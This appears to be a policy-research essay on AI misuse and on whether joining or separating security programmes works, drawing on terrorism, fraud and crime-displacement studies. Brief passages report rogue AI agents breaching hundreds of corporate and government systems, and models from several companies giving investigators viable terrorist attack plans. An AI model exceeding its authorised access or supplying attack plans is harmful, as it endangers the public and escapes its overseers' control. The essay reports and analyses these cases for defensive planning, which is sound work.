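Each of these exercises centres on a single harm area, even when it involves people from several professions. An exercise can show that health and security officials struggle to share information about an outbreak. To test whether the biology and cyber specialists at an AI company would recognise that they were looking at the same customer, the designers would have to include that customer in the exercise.

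### What the expert scenarios claim

The Belfer Center, part of the Harvard Kennedy School, published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone badly wrong and look for the decisions that could have led to it. The paper presents nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack that AI makes possible, along with two hypothetical examples. The researchers based these on current evidence about how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack.

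Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that they count an event as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, as in California's SB 53 (Pazzanese, 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*). Casper and his colleagues hope to help prevent such an attack or, if one happens, to better inform the debate afterwards so that it does not happen again.

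Casper predicts that the attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded model that its developer hosts. This would be wrong if the attackers used a well-safeguarded hosted model, so it can be tested. But people would judge the safeguards after they had failed, when it might be hard to call them good. The prediction would be more useful if researchers set a measure of "poorly safeguarded" in advance, such as the time experts need to find a universal jailbreak.

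The pre-mortem spreads responsibility across several organisations, which is better than asking only what the AI company did wrong. But a search for mistakes works best where someone failed to carry out a duty, and coverage gaps and connection gaps may involve no such failure.

*Converging Risks* (2026), from the think tank the Federation of American Scientists, draws on workshops with more than 300 people about AI and biosecurity, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and military use. A common theme was that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor". The federation thinks the risk comes from the way capable tools interact with institutions and infrastructure.

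They use a standard formula from national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers who might attack and what they can do, vulnerability covers the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence covers the harm that would follow. The paper argues that AI may increase all three at once. If it raised each by a hypothetical 20%, risk, as the product of the three, would rise by about 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73). Three specialists who each looked at one factor might all describe the change as modest.

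The formula explains why small changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't show that they have. It is meant as a working model, and its three factors have no agreed units. It also applies most naturally to one kind of attack at a time, so an analyst would have to account separately for any operation that combines several.

The authors want governments to build technical expertise, channels to AI developers and coordination across domains. They also ask policymakers to state their assumptions about AI, including what evidence would change their minds and whether it is likely to arrive in time. This is good advice whatever one thinks of convergence, but the evidence for convergence is weaker. People who accept an invitation to a workshop on how AI affects global risk probably already believe that it does, and influence operations were not one of the four main subjects. The Future of Life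 Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the work, although the report does not necessarily reflect its views.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises an earlier roundtable in the same project, held in July 2025 with about 50 experts from government, universities and industry. They identified a lack of "translation capacity" between AI developers and government. Private companies understand the most advanced models, but public bodies have to oversee them and respond to a crisis. Participants thought the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was the obvious organisation to connect the two, but doubted it had enough staff and money. They also said it is often unclear who is responsible when misuse of an AI system leads to harm, which gives companies less reason to prevent it.

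The European officials in RAND's exercises had the same trouble when they had to rely on the developer's account of its own model. Two groups in different countries thus reached similar conclusions by different methods, which makes this the best-supported claim about gaps between institutions. But this gap is between companies and governments, and closing it would not necessarily connect specialists in different threats. A well-staffed agency could still receive one briefing about biology and another about hacking and never compare them.

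Scenarios are useful for finding possibilities that nobody has considered, but much less useful for judging how likely they are. *Dark Speculation* (2025) notes that assigning probabilities is difficult because nobody can list all the ways AI might cause harm. It considers an approach like that of a US terrorism insurance programme, in which experts first write a detailed account of an event and others then estimate its effects. This at least separates imagining an event from estimating it. Without that separation, a detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes the full story less likely.

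### The case for simple attacks

Many terrorism specialists doubt that attackers will want complicated operations. Each extra step is another chance to fail and may require more people, money and time, all of which increase the risk of discovery. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes terrorist groups as short of resources, under heavy pressure from security services and generally averse to risk. They therefore tend to choose cheap, reliable weapons such as guns and homemade explosives.

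AI has not obviously changed this. According to *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, language models can make some terrorist activities more efficient, but there is limited evidence that they make groups significantly more capable, and many of the feared uses remain hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly expects extremists to use whatever commercial and open-source tools are available, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". These works are not independent, since the CSIS piece quotes the language-model article on the influence of worst-case scenarios, and the UDLAP piece appears to be a digest of the CSIS one.

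History gives some support to the sceptics. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, recounts the fears that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Osama bin Laden had said that al-Qaeda possessed such weapons, and in 2003 a militant Saudi cleric issued a religious ruling that allowed their use against large numbers of American civilians. Dick Cheney, the US vice-president, took the danger very seriously. Al-Qaeda had the motive and the permission, but it never attacked the United States with such weapons. Bergen calls this a history of hype, but in his subtitle he also allows for "the possibility of a dystopian future", since groups that failed for lack of skill might do better with expert help.

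The experts at the 2025 roundtable similarly said that cybercriminals still relied mostly on deceptive emails, stolen passwords and known software flaws. One participant observed that people who are making plenty of money have no reason to build new tools. That part of the discussion is now out of date. Pazzanese reports that by October 2026, rogue agents from four AI companies had breached hundreds of corporate and government systems. The incidents show that AI systems can now carry out far more of a cyberattack than the participants had seen, although the breaches were not cases of misuse.

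AI could also weaken the argument that complicated plans are more likely to fail. If one person can use AI agents for work that once needed a team, they can add a step without recruiting another accomplice who might make a mistake or talk to the police. Steps that involve physical materials would still be difficult, which may be one reason the known compound operations combine hacking, surveillance, fraud and influence.

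The sceptics are also writing mainly about terrorists. A military intelligence service such as the GRU, which carried out the 2016 operation, has more people, more money and less to fear from arrest. An operation can also cross domains without being complicated. Once hackers have stolen a set of emails, publishing them takes little extra work. The hackers who attacked EMA only selected emails and added some screenshots and a few titles. Attackers' preference for simple plans is therefore a good reason to doubt elaborate scenarios that combine biology with many other domains, but it gives little reason to expect hacking and influence operations to stay separate.

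Broekaret and Clarke, who study how jihadist groups adopt technology, think that naive optimism about AI and predictions of pandemonium will both look wrong in time. They point out that al-Qaeda and Islamic State are highly decentralised and inspire people who act alone, so tools that make attacks easier to plan and prepare are especially useful to their followers.

There is now some direct evidence of such use. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026), who also worked on the Belfer pre-mortem, interviewed former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. Juelich describes a group that uses AI for combat, daily operations and propaganda. Former members may exaggerate or misremember, and interviews cannot show how much difference the technology made. But the former members describe an established group using AI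 to improve what it already did, as the sceptics would expect.

This makes weak safeguards against ordinary violence more worrying. Juelich reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. The plans included bombings and attacks on the electrical grid, and none involved an exotic weapon. The finding doesn't show that a novice could carry out the plans, or that the same information was unavailable elsewhere.

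A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional threats as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and hire terrorism experts to help. This may give conventional threats too much weight, since a pandemic could kill far more people. But if most attackers do prefer simple methods, a company that spends nearly all its effort on the worst imaginable attack will be least prepared for the kind it should most expect.

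## Whether attackers switch targets when one is hardened

Attackers who prefer simple methods usually have several to choose from. If a company blocks one and they switch to another, the company has prevented less harm than its records suggest. The argument that the weakest defence decides the outcome depends on attackers being willing to switch. How often they do is an empirical question, which researchers have studied in terrorism, card fraud and ordinary crime.

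The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, part of a guide for police, lists five forms of displacement. After a block of flats fits window locks, burglars may go to another block, come back at another time, pick a different target, find another way in or take up a different crime. People who misuse AI have similar options. If a model refuses to help someone with biological misuse, they could try another company's model, look for a way past the same safeguard, or attempt a cyberattack instead. Only the switch to a cyberattack takes them from one threat-specific defence to another.

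### Airport metal detectors and fortified embassies

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and airports in other countries soon did the same. Before US screening began, there were more than 16 hijackings a quarter worldwide (Sandler, 2003, *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*).

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to check whether other attacks increased as hijackings fell. Their model predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of all kinds, and estimates how much each number changed when a new security measure began.

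The arrival of the detectors coincided with 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage-takings that did not involve aircraft, and 7 more assassinations. These additional attacks outnumber the hijackings prevented, although threats and incidents involving diplomats also fell. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) point out in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* that hijackings and other hostage-takings can both bring ransoms, prisoner releases and extensive publicity. They add that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings, so the switch could have hurt more people even if the number of attacks had stayed the same.

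The United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, and attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three. In the long run, Enders and Sandler found fewer attacks in which terrorists seized a building and held hostages, but more assassinations. Sandler attributes this to attackers waiting for diplomats and military staff to leave the protected compounds.

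The increase in other attacks is harder to interpret than the fall in hijackings. Enders and Sandler counted attacks, not attackers, so they could not tell whether the people who took hostages in 1974 would otherwise have hijacked a plane. Hostage-taking may have been growing for reasons unrelated to the fall in hijackings.

The detectors may also have caused less of the fall in hijackings than it seems, because some would-be hijackers may have feared prison more than the detectors. Landes found in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* that the proportion of hijackers caught within a year rose from 15% in 1968 to 60% in 1972, and that the authorities caught all of them between 1973 and 1976.

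Estimates of the effect also vary. Sandler cites an earlier calculation of almost 11 fewer hijackings a quarter, rather than 14. CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports*, a US Justice Department summary of a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, gives an average of about six fewer per period.

That review collected 28 estimates of the effect of airport security. The 12 that showed a fall in attacks all measured hijackings, and the 13 that showed an increase all measured other kinds of attack. Displacement would produce this pattern, but the estimates came from a handful of studies of largely the same events, so they are not independent of one another. The evidence on embassies was weaker, with 19 of 28 estimates showing no clear effect.

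### Later studies of terrorism

Criminologists who returned to the question with newer data have mostly found less displacement. Hsu (2011), in *Unstoppable?*, examined whether three counterterrorism measures led terrorists to change their weapons, targets or types of attack, and in most cases found no displacement. The results for metal detectors were more mixed among groups that had attacked aviation before 1973, with some alternatives becoming more common and others less.

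Another fear is that terrorists will respond to better security with deadlier attacks on the same targets. The University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* describes research by Hsu and McDowall on the protection of aviation and American diplomats between 1970 and 2001. They found that attacks on these targets did not become deadlier. This doesn't contradict the finding about kidnappings, which concerned attacks elsewhere.

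Attackers might also switch to targets in another country. Sandler noted that there were no international terrorist attacks on American soil in 2000 but 200 on American interests abroad, and took this as a sign that security at home was deflecting attacks overseas. But Americans abroad may have been easier for foreign groups to reach regardless of security at home.

Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, used data on attacks between 1994 and 2013 to test whether the security measures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 pushed terrorists towards American targets overseas. Attacks fell both inside the United States and on its interests elsewhere. Hsu and colleagues think most hostile groups were busy with conflicts at home and could not easily operate far away.

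They regard this as a convincing rejection of displacement, which goes a little too far. The United States was also attacking al-Qaeda's camps and leaders, which could have reduced attacks abroad even if better security at home was pushing some attacks there. Attacks abroad were also more likely to kill someone than before 2001.

Israel's West Bank Barrier allows a better comparison, because the government built it in sections over several years. Perry, Apel and colleagues (2017), in *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism*, compared the timing and location of attacks from 1999 to 2011 with the progress of construction. They concluded that the barrier and the security operations around it had reduced suicide bombings and other attacks with little if any displacement. In some places, attackers turned to opportunistic attacks that needed less planning. Attacks and deaths also fell on the Palestinian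 side. Perry and colleagues could not separate the barrier's effect from that of the security operations.

Similarly, *Incorporating Ideas of Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, a University of Maryland thesis, found no evidence that government action against extremists in the animal-rights and environmental movements had displaced their activity.

Terrorists' choices change, which is one reason for caution about all the studies based on trends. Clauset (2010) found that Palestinian groups responded to public support, competition with one another and the countermeasures they expected, and that these relationships often varied considerably. An estimate of how readily groups switched in the 1970s may therefore not apply to later groups, let alone to people misusing AI.

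### Chip cards and online fraud

The numbers are clearer for fraud, because banks record it in dollars. Criminals could copy the magnetic stripe on an older payment card and use the copy in a shop. A chip is much harder to copy, but it doesn't stop someone from typing a stolen card number into a website. In December 2016, while American banks and shops were adopting chips, Cordray (2016), in *Why US Card Fraud Is Now Present and Accounted For*, expected fraud to move to remote payments, as it already had in other developed countries.

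The official figures fit that prediction. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, report that the share of in-person card spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. Over the same year, fraud changed as follows:

| Measure | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit-card fraud | $3.05 billion | $2.62 billion |
| All in-person card fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
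| Remote card fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| In-person fraud per $100 spent in person | 12.2 cents | 9.3 cents |
| Remote fraud per $100 spent remotely | 15.5 cents | 18.7 cents |
| All card fraud per $100 spent | 13.6 cents | 13.5 cents |

Part of the increase in remote fraud came from growth in remote payments, such as online purchases, which raises the amount of fraud even if the fraud rate stays the same. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that the number of remote card payments grew roughly twice as fast as the number of in-person payments between 2012 and 2015. At the 2015 fraud rate, remote fraud would have reached about $3.77 billion in 2016. The remaining $0.80 billion of remote fraud that year was due to a higher fraud rate, and is slightly more than the $0.77 billion fall in in-person fraud.

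Fraud rates for both in-person and remote payments had been rising before 2015, so the increase in remote fraud does not necessarily mean that criminals simply moved online and the chips achieved nothing overall. Without chips, in-person fraud might well have kept rising, in which case they prevented more than the $0.77 billion. Remote fraud might also have risen without them, in which case less of the increase was displacement. Gerdes and colleagues caution that two years of data support only limited conclusions, and think that better techniques for online fraud probably contributed to the increase.

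Criminals may also have turned to applying for cards under false or stolen identities. This type of fraud rose from $210 million to $360 million in the same year. A bank that tracked only counterfeit cards would have seen a success, even though the overall rate of fraud losses barely changed.

### Burglary, theft and other ordinary crime

There is far more research on ordinary crime, and it provides the strongest evidence that separately built defences can add up. Guerette and Bowers (2009) started with more than 200 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as locks and cameras. They were able to check whether crime had moved using 102 of these evaluations, which provided 574 observations.

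They found signs of displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27% they found a spread of benefits, meaning that crime also fell at places or targets the measure did not cover. This may happen because criminals don't know exactly where the protection ends, so they avoid more than they need to. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing adds that when displacement occurs, it tends to be smaller than the reduction in crime at the protected target.

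The 26% figure is a share of observations, not of criminals who moved elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently judged whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement, which is weaker than showing that displacement occurred. A single evaluation could contribute many observations, and the average was between five and six.

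A bigger problem is that researchers can only find displacement where they look. They can easily compare burglaries on neighbouring streets, but if a burglar takes up online fraud, the frauds appear only in another agency's records. Evaluations of locks and cameras are therefore better evidence about moves to nearby targets than about moves to a completely different crime.

Studying larger areas partly solves this problem. Telep, Weisburd and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, reviewed 43 studies of measures covering areas larger than a few high-crime streets. They too concluded that displacement was uncommon. None of the 43 studies was a randomised experiment, so other changes in the same areas could have affected the results.

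### What decides whether attackers move

These findings conflict less than they seem. Whether attackers switch targets depends on whether another target serves their goal, whether they have the skills to attack it, and how much time, effort or money switching takes.

Card fraud meets all of these conditions. A criminal who wants money doesn't care whether it comes from a shop or a website. The same stolen card number can be useful in both, and using it online is no more trouble than taking a counterfeit card to a shop, so we would expect fraud to move online.

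Whether hijackers could switch targets depended on their goals. Groups that wanted ransoms or the release of prisoners could get them by taking hostages somewhere else. But Bandyopadhyay and Sandler also describe people who hijacked American planes around 1980 to seek asylum in Cuba. Kidnapping a diplomat would not have taken them there, so they found ways around the metal detectors. An attacker with no good alternative may give up or put more effort into defeating the original defence.

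Attackers' skills affect which alternatives are realistic. Terrorists switch most readily between attacks that need similar logistics. They may also find it easier to move to a simpler method than to a harder one. Attackers near the West Bank Barrier, for example, turned to attacks that required less planning.

The difficulty of moving helps explain why attacks on American interests abroad did not increase after 2001. Hsu and colleagues note that only a handful of anti-American groups had ever carried out attacks in other countries. Many burglars probably face a similar but smaller difficulty, since they know their own area and may not want to learn another.

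A defence can be worth having even if blocked attackers often switch targets. If a substitute attack does as much harm as the original, the defence reduces total harm as long as at least one blocked attacker gives up. If the substitute does twice as much harm, it still does so as long as fewer than half of the blocked attackers switch.

### Which moves are likely in AI misuse

No published study appears to have measured how often people who fail to misuse AI for one purpose go on to misuse it for another. The closest evidence is of people changing suppliers, as in the cases AI companies have reported involving repeat offenders and the life-science platform.

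Switching to another company's AI model meets the conditions for displacement at least as well as card fraud does. The user keeps the same goal, needs almost no new skills and may be able to open another account within minutes. If one company strengthens its biology safeguards, people seeking to misuse its model for biology are therefore more likely to switch to another company's model than to cyberattacks. The main limit is that the remaining models may be less capable.

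Whether an attacker moves to a different harm area depends much more on what they want. The table applies the three conditions to some common aims. Its entries are judgements, since nobody has measured these moves.

| Aim | Harm areas that could serve it | Do skills transfer? | Cost of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Hacking, fraud | Often, especially with AI help | Low |
| Political influence or control | Influence operations, surveillance, hacking | Often, especially with AI help | Low for a government, higher for an individual |
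| Killing many people | Biological, chemical and conventional weapons | Only partly | High where the weapon needs special materials or equipment |

Anthropic's cases fit these groups fairly well, but they show people combining activities rather than switching from one to another. A group that already combines two activities might find it easier to switch between them, or it might need both and be unable to replace either.

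General-purpose models probably make switching easier. A fraudster who wanted to break into computers used to have to learn how or find a partner, but now the model that writes the fraudster's messages might also help with the code. This weakens one of the main reasons ordinary criminals stick to crimes they know how to commit. Displacement may therefore be more common among people who misuse AI than evidence from burglary suggests.

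Attackers are less likely to switch to a kind of misuse that requires physical work. Someone who fails at biological misuse could turn to hacking more easily than a hacker could turn to biology, so better defences against cyberattacks or influence operations are unlikely to push many people towards pathogens.

The most worrying switch between harm areas may be from biological weapons to conventional ones. A terrorist can kill people with either, and conventional attacks usually take less skill. Anthropic's and OpenAI's main frameworks have thresholds for biological weapons but not for conventional ones. Diverting a terrorist from a pathogen to a bomb might prevent a pandemic, but the bomb would kill people who might have lived if the model had refused to help with both.

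AI safeguards against one kind of misuse could also reduce other kinds. When a company bans someone for cyber misuse, that person also loses the account's help with fraud and propaganda. People who know a company watches closely for one kind of misuse may assume it watches as closely for the rest. Sandler recommends reducing terrorists' resources, arguing that this should reduce every kind of attack. Bans have this broad effect only if the person can't quickly get another account.

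AI companies could measure some of this displacement. When a company strengthens its safeguards in one harm area, it could track the accounts the new safeguards block and count how many then attempt another kind of misuse. Introducing the change to different groups of customers at different times would help separate its effect from other trends, as building the West Bank Barrier in sections did. The company would have to keep its detection in other areas unchanged during the test, or it might mistake better detection for displacement. It would still miss anyone who switched to a competitor or a downloaded model, so several companies would need to compare their results.

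## Integrated and separate security programmes compared

Governments and companies have gone beyond agreeing to compare results, joining separate defences through measures that range from shared analysis centres to full mergers. In an integrated programme, one team or shared system handles several threats, while in a siloed programme each threat has its own team. Most evaluations of integrated programmes come from the United States, and none is an experiment that chose at random which programmes to join. Governments tend to reorganise programmes that are already in trouble. A merged office may therefore do badly because of problems it inherited, or seem to improve only because its predecessors were at their worst just before the merger.

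### Why the United States joined its counterterrorism work

The case for integration rests mainly on the attacks of 11 September 2001. In early 2000 the CIA learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had an American visa and that Nawaf al-Hazmi, another suspected member, had flown to Los Angeles. It did not have them added to the watchlist until August 2001. FBI agents began looking for Mihdhar about two weeks before both men helped to hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix had warned colleagues about suspicious flight students, and in August agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who was also training to fly. The people handling each lead knew little or nothing about the other leads.

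The 9/11 Commission argued that phrases such as "information sharing" and "connecting the dots" described "the symptoms, not the disease". In every missed opportunity it examined, nobody was firmly in charge of the case and able to draw intelligence from anywhere in government, assign tasks to different agencies, follow their progress and take obstacles to someone who could remove them. A Columbia Gorge News article for the 25th anniversary of the attacks recalls a related finding that officials had failed to imagine how an enemy might exploit the divisions between institutions.

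This diagnosis is more useful than general advice to share information, because someone who receives information about every part of an operation may still do nothing if dealing with the whole operation is not their job. But the Commission was working backwards from a known plot, so its investigators knew which few of the thousands of reports that agencies handled were important. They could not show that a case manager would have picked out the same ones in time.

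In 2004 Congress created the National Counterterrorism Center, which brought together the activities of many agencies, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The CIA and FBI kept their own counterterrorism staff, so the merger was only partial.

The new centre failed publicly on 25 December 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria the month before, and intelligence agencies had separate signs that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning an attack. A White House review concluded that analysts could have found the relevant information but did not connect it. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the centre was not adequately organised for its task, and that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking all terrorist threats. These findings were close to the Commission's five years earlier,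 even though analysts could now get the information much more easily.

The case shows that a government can fix access to information without settling who is responsible for acting on it. One failure doesn't show that the centre made things worse. Successes in counterterrorism often stay secret, and the number of attacks since 2001 also reflects wars, stronger cockpit doors and many other changes.

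### Fusion centres and the problem of counting

American states and cities tried something similar with fusion centres. Dansky (2012), of the American Civil Liberties Union, describes these as state-run collaborations in which police and other public agencies share information with one another, the federal government and often private companies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) supported them with grants but couldn't be sure how much it had spent. Security Magazine reports government estimates ranging from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion.

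In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee published the results of a two-year inquiry. Its investigators judged the centres mainly by their intelligence reports to DHS, and examined 610 drafts from a 13-month period. DHS had cancelled 188 of them, nearly a third, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules that protect civil liberties. Of the 386 unclassified reports that DHS published, the investigators could connect only 94, about a quarter, to terrorism in any way.

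Some of the reports were about ordinary religious life. One covered a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, and others discussed Americans who spoke at mosques. Asking people to pass on weak suspicions, most of which will concern innocent people, predictably produces such reports. An AI company that pools suspicions therefore needs rules about what counts as a suspicion, and its staff must not treat a report as proof.

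DHS called the inquiry outdated and inaccurate. It also complained that the investigators had focused on what the centres produced and ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012), DHS officials credited the centres with helping to uncover terrorist plots, including a 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. Within about a week, the subcommittee's parent committee denounced the report and praised the centres' role in terrorism cases.

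PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, gave some weight to the criticisms because the inquiry was long, independent and supported by both parties, but thought the objections made sweeping conclusions difficult. That seems fair, since a phone call between a local detective and a federal analyst can be valuable without producing a report to count. Many centres had also taken on ordinary crime and natural disasters, so a report unrelated to terrorism might still have helped someone. But a list of successful cases does not establish what would have happened without the centres, and DHS had no good measure to replace the one it rejected.

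### A centre that depended on other agencies' data

The National Biosurveillance Integration Center is a closer parallel to AI teams that share signals but stay separate. Congress set up the centre within DHS in 2007 to help recognise disease outbreaks sooner by combining information about people, animals, plants, food and the environment. A new strain of flu, for example, might first appear in dead poultry and then in a hospital, and the two reports would go to different agencies. The agencies that collected the information kept their own staff and systems.

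The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has reviewed the centre several times. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2009) found that the centre lacked data and staff from the agencies it was supposed to connect. Some agencies did not trust the centre to use their information properly, and others saw no benefit in working with it because its purpose was unclear.

GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) draws on interviews with 19 federal agencies and departments and a survey that all of them answered. Only five said they shared their data with the centre, and legal restrictions were among the reasons others did not. Only three had provided a dedicated liaison. Of the 11 with key roles in biosurveillance, eight said the centre's reports did little or nothing to help them identify outbreaks. Most of them already got the information faster, directly from one another.

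The specialists had already built working connections of their own, and the centre added another step. Anyone designing a shared system for AI misuse would benefit from first finding out which specialists already work together. The centre's budget of $10 million to $13 million a year was also small for a task that covered most of the federal government. The auditors did not recommend a single remedy, but their options included giving the centre more power to obtain data, handing its task to another agency and repealing the law that created it.

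The situation had improved by the time of GAO's *Biodefense* (2023). Officials from 11 of 12 federal agencies said they used the centre's reports, along with other sources, to follow outbreaks around the world. Several found the reports particularly helpful early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when little was known about the disease. A central office may be most valuable at such times, because the usual contacts do not yet have much information to share with one another.

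These figures can't be compared directly with those from 2015. The auditors chose people who knew the centre's reports or took part in its activities, which probably favoured satisfied users. Reading a report to keep informed is also a much lower standard than relying on it to identify an outbreak. GAO found that the centre's plans still lacked clear measures of performance. For example, one goal was to strengthen relationships with other parts of DHS, but the plans gave no further details. Congress created the centre to detect outbreaks sooner, but sixteen years later the reviews still gave no figure for how much sooner it did so.

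### The rise and end of a merged weapons office

DHS went further in 2017 and merged the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office and the Office of Health Affairs into the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, according to Federal News Network. The new office handled chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and also took charge of the biosurveillance centre. Congress wrote the office into law the following year.

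DHS wanted the merger to give outsiders and its own agencies a clearer point of contact. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2016) found that DHS had not fully assessed what problems a merger might cause, had not compared the costs with the benefits, and had consulted few people outside the department. DHS refused to do this extra analysis, which it considered unnecessary and potentially disruptive, but it followed GAO's advice on how to carry out a merger. The new office appointed a leadership team for the transition, set up at least 17 working groups, and required all its staff to join one.

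Sherman and Bawden (2022), in *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction*, summarised the auditors' findings for the Senate. One of the old offices had worked with physicists and police to detect and prevent attacks, while the other had worked with public health officials to prepare for and respond to them. Some employees of the merged office could not see how their work was supposed to fit together, and frequent changes of leadership added to the confusion. In 2019 the office ranked last in the federal government for employee engagement.

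Staff survey results did improve. The share who knew how their work related to the office's goals rose from 45% in 2019 to 75% in 2020, and the share who thought the office was accomplishing its mission rose from 28% to 48%. But the response rate fell from 83% to 68%, so part of the rise may reflect who replied. The office's position relative to others barely changed. Federal News Network's *How one DHS office is trying to bounce back amid low morale* reports that it ranked 457th out of 459 in 2023.

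Low morale is a problem, but it is not a measure of protection. For that, the best evidence comes from the people who used the office's services. GAO held 12 discussion groups with police, fire and health officials from 15 places, and also interviewed officials at other federal agencies:

- **Nuclear and radiological threats:** All six groups in this area said the office had helped them to get detection equipment. However, the office had stopped analysing gaps in the country's ability to detect such threats. Officials at the Department of Defense and the border agency called that work vital, and said nobody else in government did it.
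- **Biological threats:** Local health officials generally praised the office's regional coordinators, though two of the five groups had never heard from its headquarters.
- **Chemical threats:** Neither group had heard from the office since the merger. Both consisted of officials who had taken part in an earlier pilot scheme, which ended in 2015.

These views came from a small selection of places and do not represent the whole country, but they suggest the merger connected the office's customers less than one might expect. Officials in eight of the 12 groups wanted the office to bring different places together to compare experiences, and officials in five of the groups had contacted other cities themselves.

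The loss of gap analysis is the most worrying finding for anyone considering merging AI safeguards. An office that dealt only with nuclear threats had done this analysis, but it lapsed under a successor with broader duties. Defense Daily's *After Lapse, DHS Office Renewing Focus On Nuke Detection Architecture* reports that the successor's acting head acknowledged the lapse and promised to resume the work.

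The merger may not have been the main cause of these problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration has gutted programs aimed at detecting weapons of mass destruction* (2019) reports that DHS had dismantled or cut back several such programmes over the previous two years without rigorously reviewing what weaknesses this might leave. The cuts and the merger happened at about the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. Morale had also been low across DHS since 2003. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) reports progress in some areas but says that others still needed to improve.

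By then the office's legal authority was in doubt. Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023) reported that the authority would expire that December unless Congress acted. The office's head, Mary Ellen Callahan, later told Congress that 24 of about 240 employees had left between October and February, taking more than 300 years of combined experience with them, according to Federal News Network. She defended the office again in The Hill's *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, which is unsurprising because she had led it.

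The Trump administration proposed dismantling the office, and Congress agreed in the 2026 budget law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) recounts. The explanatory statement published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, lists where its work went:

| Work | New home within DHS |
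|---|---|
| Assessing weapons risks and planning detection | Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans |
| National Biosurveillance Integration Center | Office of the Secretary |
| Radiation scanners at ports and borders | Customs and Border Protection |
| Training, help for cities and biological support | Federal Emergency Management Agency |
| Research and technical forensics | Science and Technology Directorate |
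| Portable detectors | The agencies that use them, such as the Coast Guard |

Congress also told DHS to appoint a coordinator for all these threats and to explain within 90 days how it would avoid any decline in the work. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thinks some of the moves are sensible, because border officers already operate the scanners and the emergency agency runs much of the department's training. But he expects a coordinator to have much less influence than the assistant secretary who ran the office.

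The closure is weak evidence against integration. Congress can close an office for reasons unrelated to its performance, and the new arrangement may turn out worse. The closure does allow an unusual comparison, because the same work has now been done by separate offices, a merged office, and separate offices with a coordinator. If GAO asked local officials the same questions again in a few years, it could compare the last two arrangements. That comparison would cover only one group of related weapons. The merger never included cyberattacks or influence operations, so even a great success would have revealed little about combining biological defence with cybersecurity.

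### What companies report

Many companies have had to decide whether the people who guard their buildings should work with those who guard their computers. An intruder may need to defeat both, for instance by using a stolen badge to reach a computer that is not connected to the internet. The ASIS Foundation's *The State of Security Convergence in the United States, Europe, and India* (2020) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people with senior roles in security and related fields. Of these, 24% said their organisation had merged physical and computer security, and 52% said it had merged at least two of physical security, computer security and business continuity (keeping an organisation running through a crisis).

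About 96% of the companies that had merged their security programmes reported benefits, and most thought the change had strengthened security overall. But the respondents had senior jobs, so many had probably helped make the decision they were judging. Companies that expected a merger to work were also more likely to try one, and the survey did not measure break-ins or losses before and after. ASIS International's *New ASIS Foundation Research Explores the State of Security Convergence* (2019) discloses that AlertEnterprise sponsored the study. That company sells software for managing physical and computer access together, so it would gain from more mergers.

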